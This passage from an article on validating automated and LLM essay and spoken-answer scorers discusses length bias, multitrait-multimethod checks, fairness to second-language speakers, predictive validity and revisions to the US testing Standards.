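In the tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) demonstrates this with simulated data. In 120 imaginary messages, learners of English ask a professor for more time. Kishore generated marks from 0 to 5 for three human raters and three LLMs with four prompts each, and made the LLM marks rise with message length.

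The regression showed a length effect that was not visible in the usual checks. The difference between LLM and human marks grew by 0.23 points (confidence interval 0.15 to 0.32) for each standard deviation of length, or about nine and a half words. Yet the combined LLM marks correlated at 0.88 with the average human mark and had almost the same mean. Their weighted kappa with individual raters was 0.72, which was 0.09 higher than the raters' kappa with one another.

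Kishore built the bias into the example, so the example shows that this regression can detect it, but 0.23 is not an estimate for any real LLM.

The regression has an advantage over the partial correlation because random errors in the human marks make the differences noisier but don't bias them. A perfect competency scorer would therefore show no slope, but only if it and the raters use the scale in the same way. Kishore warns that if LLM marks are more spread out than human ones, the difference will correlate with anything related to ability. Strong answers, which tend to be longer, will get an extra bonus, and weak ones an extra penalty.

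The opposite problem is likely with a scorer like Acuity Insights', which uses regression to convert features into marks, because regression usually gives marks that are closer together than the human marks it predicts. If the noisy competency scorer from the first section were fitted this way, its marks would spread only three-quarters as widely as the raters'. Its marks minus theirs would then fall by 0.10 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in writing quality. A developer might wrongly conclude that the scorer penalised good writing, when the fall came from the narrower spread of its marks.

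Kishore suggests also including the human mark in the regression, which corrects for differences in spread but brings back the problem of unreliable marks. Running the regression both with and without the human mark makes sense, because if the results are similar, neither problem is likely to explain them. Developers can also replace length with the number of misspellings, the number of stock polite phrases or a rating of the prose.

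### Comparing several qualities measured in several ways

A scorer and a human rater who read the same typed answer may make the same mistake. For a more demanding comparison, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske recommended in 1959 measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and examining all the correlations. Two measures of the same trait should correlate even if the methods are very different (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of other traits (discriminant validity). If different traits correlate highly whenever the same method measures them, the method is influencing the scores.

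For an SJT, observers could rate how well students collaborate in a real group task, and the students could take a separate writing test. The invented figures below show a reassuring result and a worrying one.

| Correlation between | Scorer that measures collaboration | Scorer that mostly measures writing |
|---|---|---|
| SJT collaboration score and observed collaboration | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| SJT collaboration score and writing test | 0.25 | 0.60 |
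| SJT collaboration score and SJT ethics score | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The last row is informative because good writing would raise both SJT scores, but it needs a comparison because collaborative people may also be more ethical. If the two scores correlate at 0.40 when human raters listen to spoken answers, but at 0.80 when the scorer rates typed ones, writing proficiency may explain some of the difference.

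In *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, Liu, McNeney and colleagues at Amazon came close to this kind of comparison. They had 3,174 recent hires at a large technology company record spoken answers to five work scenarios. Psychologists listened to each person's five answers and rated seven skills, including cooperation, active listening and oral communication. Software then transcribed the recordings, and the team trained a language model to predict the average human rating for each skill from the transcripts.

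In the held-out test data, the model's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.66 and 0.74. Discriminant validity was weaker. The human scores for the different skills overlapped strongly, and the automated scores overlapped even more. Oral communication was the most distinct skill in both human and automated scoring. Liu and colleagues suggest that the skills may go together at work, and note that each scenario was meant to draw on several of them. The method could also have contributed to the overlap. Each rater judged all seven skills after hearing the same person's answers, which could have created a halo effect, and a single model trained to predict all seven ratings would have reproduced that effect in its scores.

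The human scores were probably less reliable than the article suggests. It reports reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.94 for averaged ratings, but those figures match the standard formula's prediction for an average over all 40 raters, and at most six raters judged each person. For five or six raters, the formula gives 0.57 to 0.71, so anyone who held these ratings constant in a partial correlation would need to correct for substantial error.

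### Questionnaires and new questions

A comparison across methods is most useful when the second method requires no writing. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) scored people's written accounts for personality traits and compared the results with their self-reports. All the scoring methods showed some validity. LLMs prompted without examples did worst, and LLMs fine-tuned for the task did best. Because people answer a personality questionnaire by ticking boxes, writing quality alone can't easily explain a correlation between their answers and the scores.

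The scores agreed much more closely with human judgements of the accounts themselves, averaging 0.83 for models trained on such judgements. This higher figure is weaker evidence on whether the scores measure the intended competency or general writing proficiency, because the human judges and the models were responding to the same prose.

Chawota and colleagues also found that questions designed to bring out a particular trait worked better than general ones, because people's answers contained more information about the trait. The same should apply to an SJT. A question that requires students to say how the group will decide gives the scorer more evidence of collaboration, making a proxy less necessary.

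Developers sometimes offer evidence of a different kind, that a scorer still works on questions that were not used to train it. *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2023) brings together six studies, of which Amazon's is the fourth. The first used 7,017 answers from job applicants to seven questions, all about providing exceptional service. The researchers trained models on answers to some questions, tested them on answers to others, and found that the models could generalize to new questions, especially under certain conditions.

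Accurate scoring on new questions shows that a model has learned more than the vocabulary of one scenario. It doesn't show that the model has learned the competency, because writing quality carries over to new questions at least as easily. A more revealing test would apply a model trained on service questions to answers about another competency, such as planning. If it predicted the marks for planning almost as well as those for service, it would probably be measuring something general, such as verbal skill.

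### Do equally competent people get equal scores?

If a scorer rewards polished English, people who speak English as a second language should score lower than equally competent native speakers. A difference in average scores isn't enough to show this, because the groups may differ in competency or experience, so the comparison has to be between people at the same level of competency.

In practice, that usually means comparing people with the same human mark, and errors in those marks distort this comparison too. Suppose one group is half a standard deviation more competent than the other, and the human marks have a reliability of 0.70. A perfect scorer would still show a gap of 0.15 standard deviations (0.5 × 0.30) between members of the two groups with equal human marks. But if the raters and the scorer both unfairly mark down clumsy English, the comparison may show no gap at all.

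Liu and colleagues report gaps for both kinds of scoring without matching people on competency. The gaps are in standard deviations, and a negative number means a group's average was lower than that of White employees.

| Group | Human scores | Automated scores |
|---|---|---|
| All Asian employees | −0.43 | −0.50 |
| Asian employees from English-speaking countries | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Asian employees from other countries | −0.56 | −0.68 |

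The gap is much larger for people from countries where English is not the main language, and the automated scores widen it only for them. A penalty for non-native English would produce this pattern. Transcription errors could also produce it, because the software got 21 per cent of words wrong for Chinese-accented speech and 18 per cent for Indian-accented speech, compared with 11 per cent for American-accented speech.

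Yet in raw points, the overall gap was slightly smaller with automated scoring, at 0.18 instead of 0.20. It grew in standard deviations because the automated scores varied less. The standardised gap is what matters to an employer who hires the top-ranked applicants, but its increase is weak evidence that the model added a new bias against the way people spoke.

The team had also trained one of its two combined models to make scores less dependent on demographic group. Such training can narrow a score gap between groups without removing its cause. A model could still give higher scores for fluent English and offset the effect on group averages in other ways, so equal averages wouldn't show that language had no influence on its scores.

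### Do the scores predict what people go on to do?

A scorer that measures collaboration should help predict how well people work with others. Liu and colleagues compared scores with managers' ratings of 290 employees. The table shows some of the correlations with overall job performance.

| Measure | Human scores | Automated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation and coordination | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Oral communication | 0.16 | 0.17 |
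| Average of all seven skills | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The correlations are low, partly because the company had already selected these employees and partly because managers' ratings are unreliable. Correcting for both raises the correlation for the average automated score to 0.23. In a subsample of 135 people in one job, adding the simulation to the company's existing tests raised the share of variation in performance explained from 2.4 to 5.2 per cent.

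The number of words people spoke had no relationship with performance (−0.01). Giving higher scores to people who spoke more would therefore not have improved the model's predictions, but this doesn't show whether the model did so.

Of the seven skills, oral communication best predicted performance ratings, with both human and automated scoring. With 290 people, the differences between skills could be due to chance, but they point to a general problem. A scorer that measured only language could predict performance ratings to some extent, because people who express themselves well may do better at work, or their managers may think more highly of them. To show that a collaboration score adds something beyond language ability, a developer should check whether it still predicts performance after controlling for language test scores.

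Performance data can also expose unfairness between groups. If a scorer takes 0.3 points off second-language speakers' scores for reasons that don't matter at work, those who score a 3 will on average do better in the job than native speakers who score a 3. Researchers look for this by testing whether the same regression line from scores to performance fits both groups. Liu and colleagues found no significant departures from a common line, but by their own calculation the test had only a 41 per cent chance of detecting a small effect for Asian employees and 14 or 15 per cent for the other minority groups. Such a test cannot support their conclusion that the scores "exhibited no predictive bias". A confidence interval and a margin chosen in advance would have shown how much bias remained possible.

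### What each kind of scorer has to show

How much of this evidence a developer needs depends partly on how easily people can inspect how the scorer works. Casabianca and colleagues, who worked at ETS, list the evidence needed for several scoring designs. For every design, they ask for evidence of how scores relate to other tests and outside measures, and how scores differ between groups. For automated scorers, they also want experts to examine answers at every score level. The table lists the main requirements specific to each automated design.

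| Design | What the developer should show |
|---|---|
| Formula using features chosen for the construct | How each feature relates to the rubric, and that no feature has too much weight |
| Model using general features of language, or an LLM's numerical representation of the text | That the human marks used for training are sound, and which parts of an answer influence the score |
| LLM prompted to give a score | Why the developer chose this LLM and prompt, whether scores stay consistent over time, and whether its stated reasons fit the construct |

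The less transparent a scorer's design, the more kinds of evidence it needs. For a model that uses general features of language, the argument for validity depends mainly on the human marks, so any doubts about those marks apply to the scorer too. A prompted LLM carries the further risk that its maker will alter or withdraw it.

Acuity Insights' scorer needs evidence from the first and last rows, because a readable formula combines the judgements of prompted LLMs.

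The LLM's stated reasons seem the least useful part of this evidence, since they may leave out the influence of the prose. Casabianca and colleagues mention sensitivity analysis for a different purpose. They suggest that developers who give an LLM extra measurements of an essay compare its scores with and without those measurements, to show that the LLM uses them. The same method can show that an LLM doesn't use something it should ignore.

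### The professional standards

These demands build on the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main professional guidance on testing in the United States. The American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publish it jointly. The current edition dates from 2014, before LLM graders existed, and according to Casabianca and colleagues it addresses automated scoring only three times. Its general principles still apply, including the need for evidence about a test's content, how test-takers reach their answers, how raters decide on marks, and how scores relate to other measures.

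The 2014 edition also had to address secrecy. According to NCME's *Testing Standards* page, companies want to protect their scoring algorithms, while the people who use the scores need to evaluate them. A two-arm experiment can ease this conflict because an outsider who can submit answers and see the marks can run one without access to the formula. Perelman tested e-rater in much the same way, through a public practice website.

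AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the 16 people in charge of revising the *Standards*. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, reports that NCME members asked for the new edition to cover AI, machine learning and automation. At a joint session in 2026, AERA and NCME presented major changes proposed for the chapters on operations, which include scoring. In June, NCME's *President's Message* (2026) reported that the revision was on track for public comment in early autumn. The 2014 text still applies until the organisations approve a new edition.
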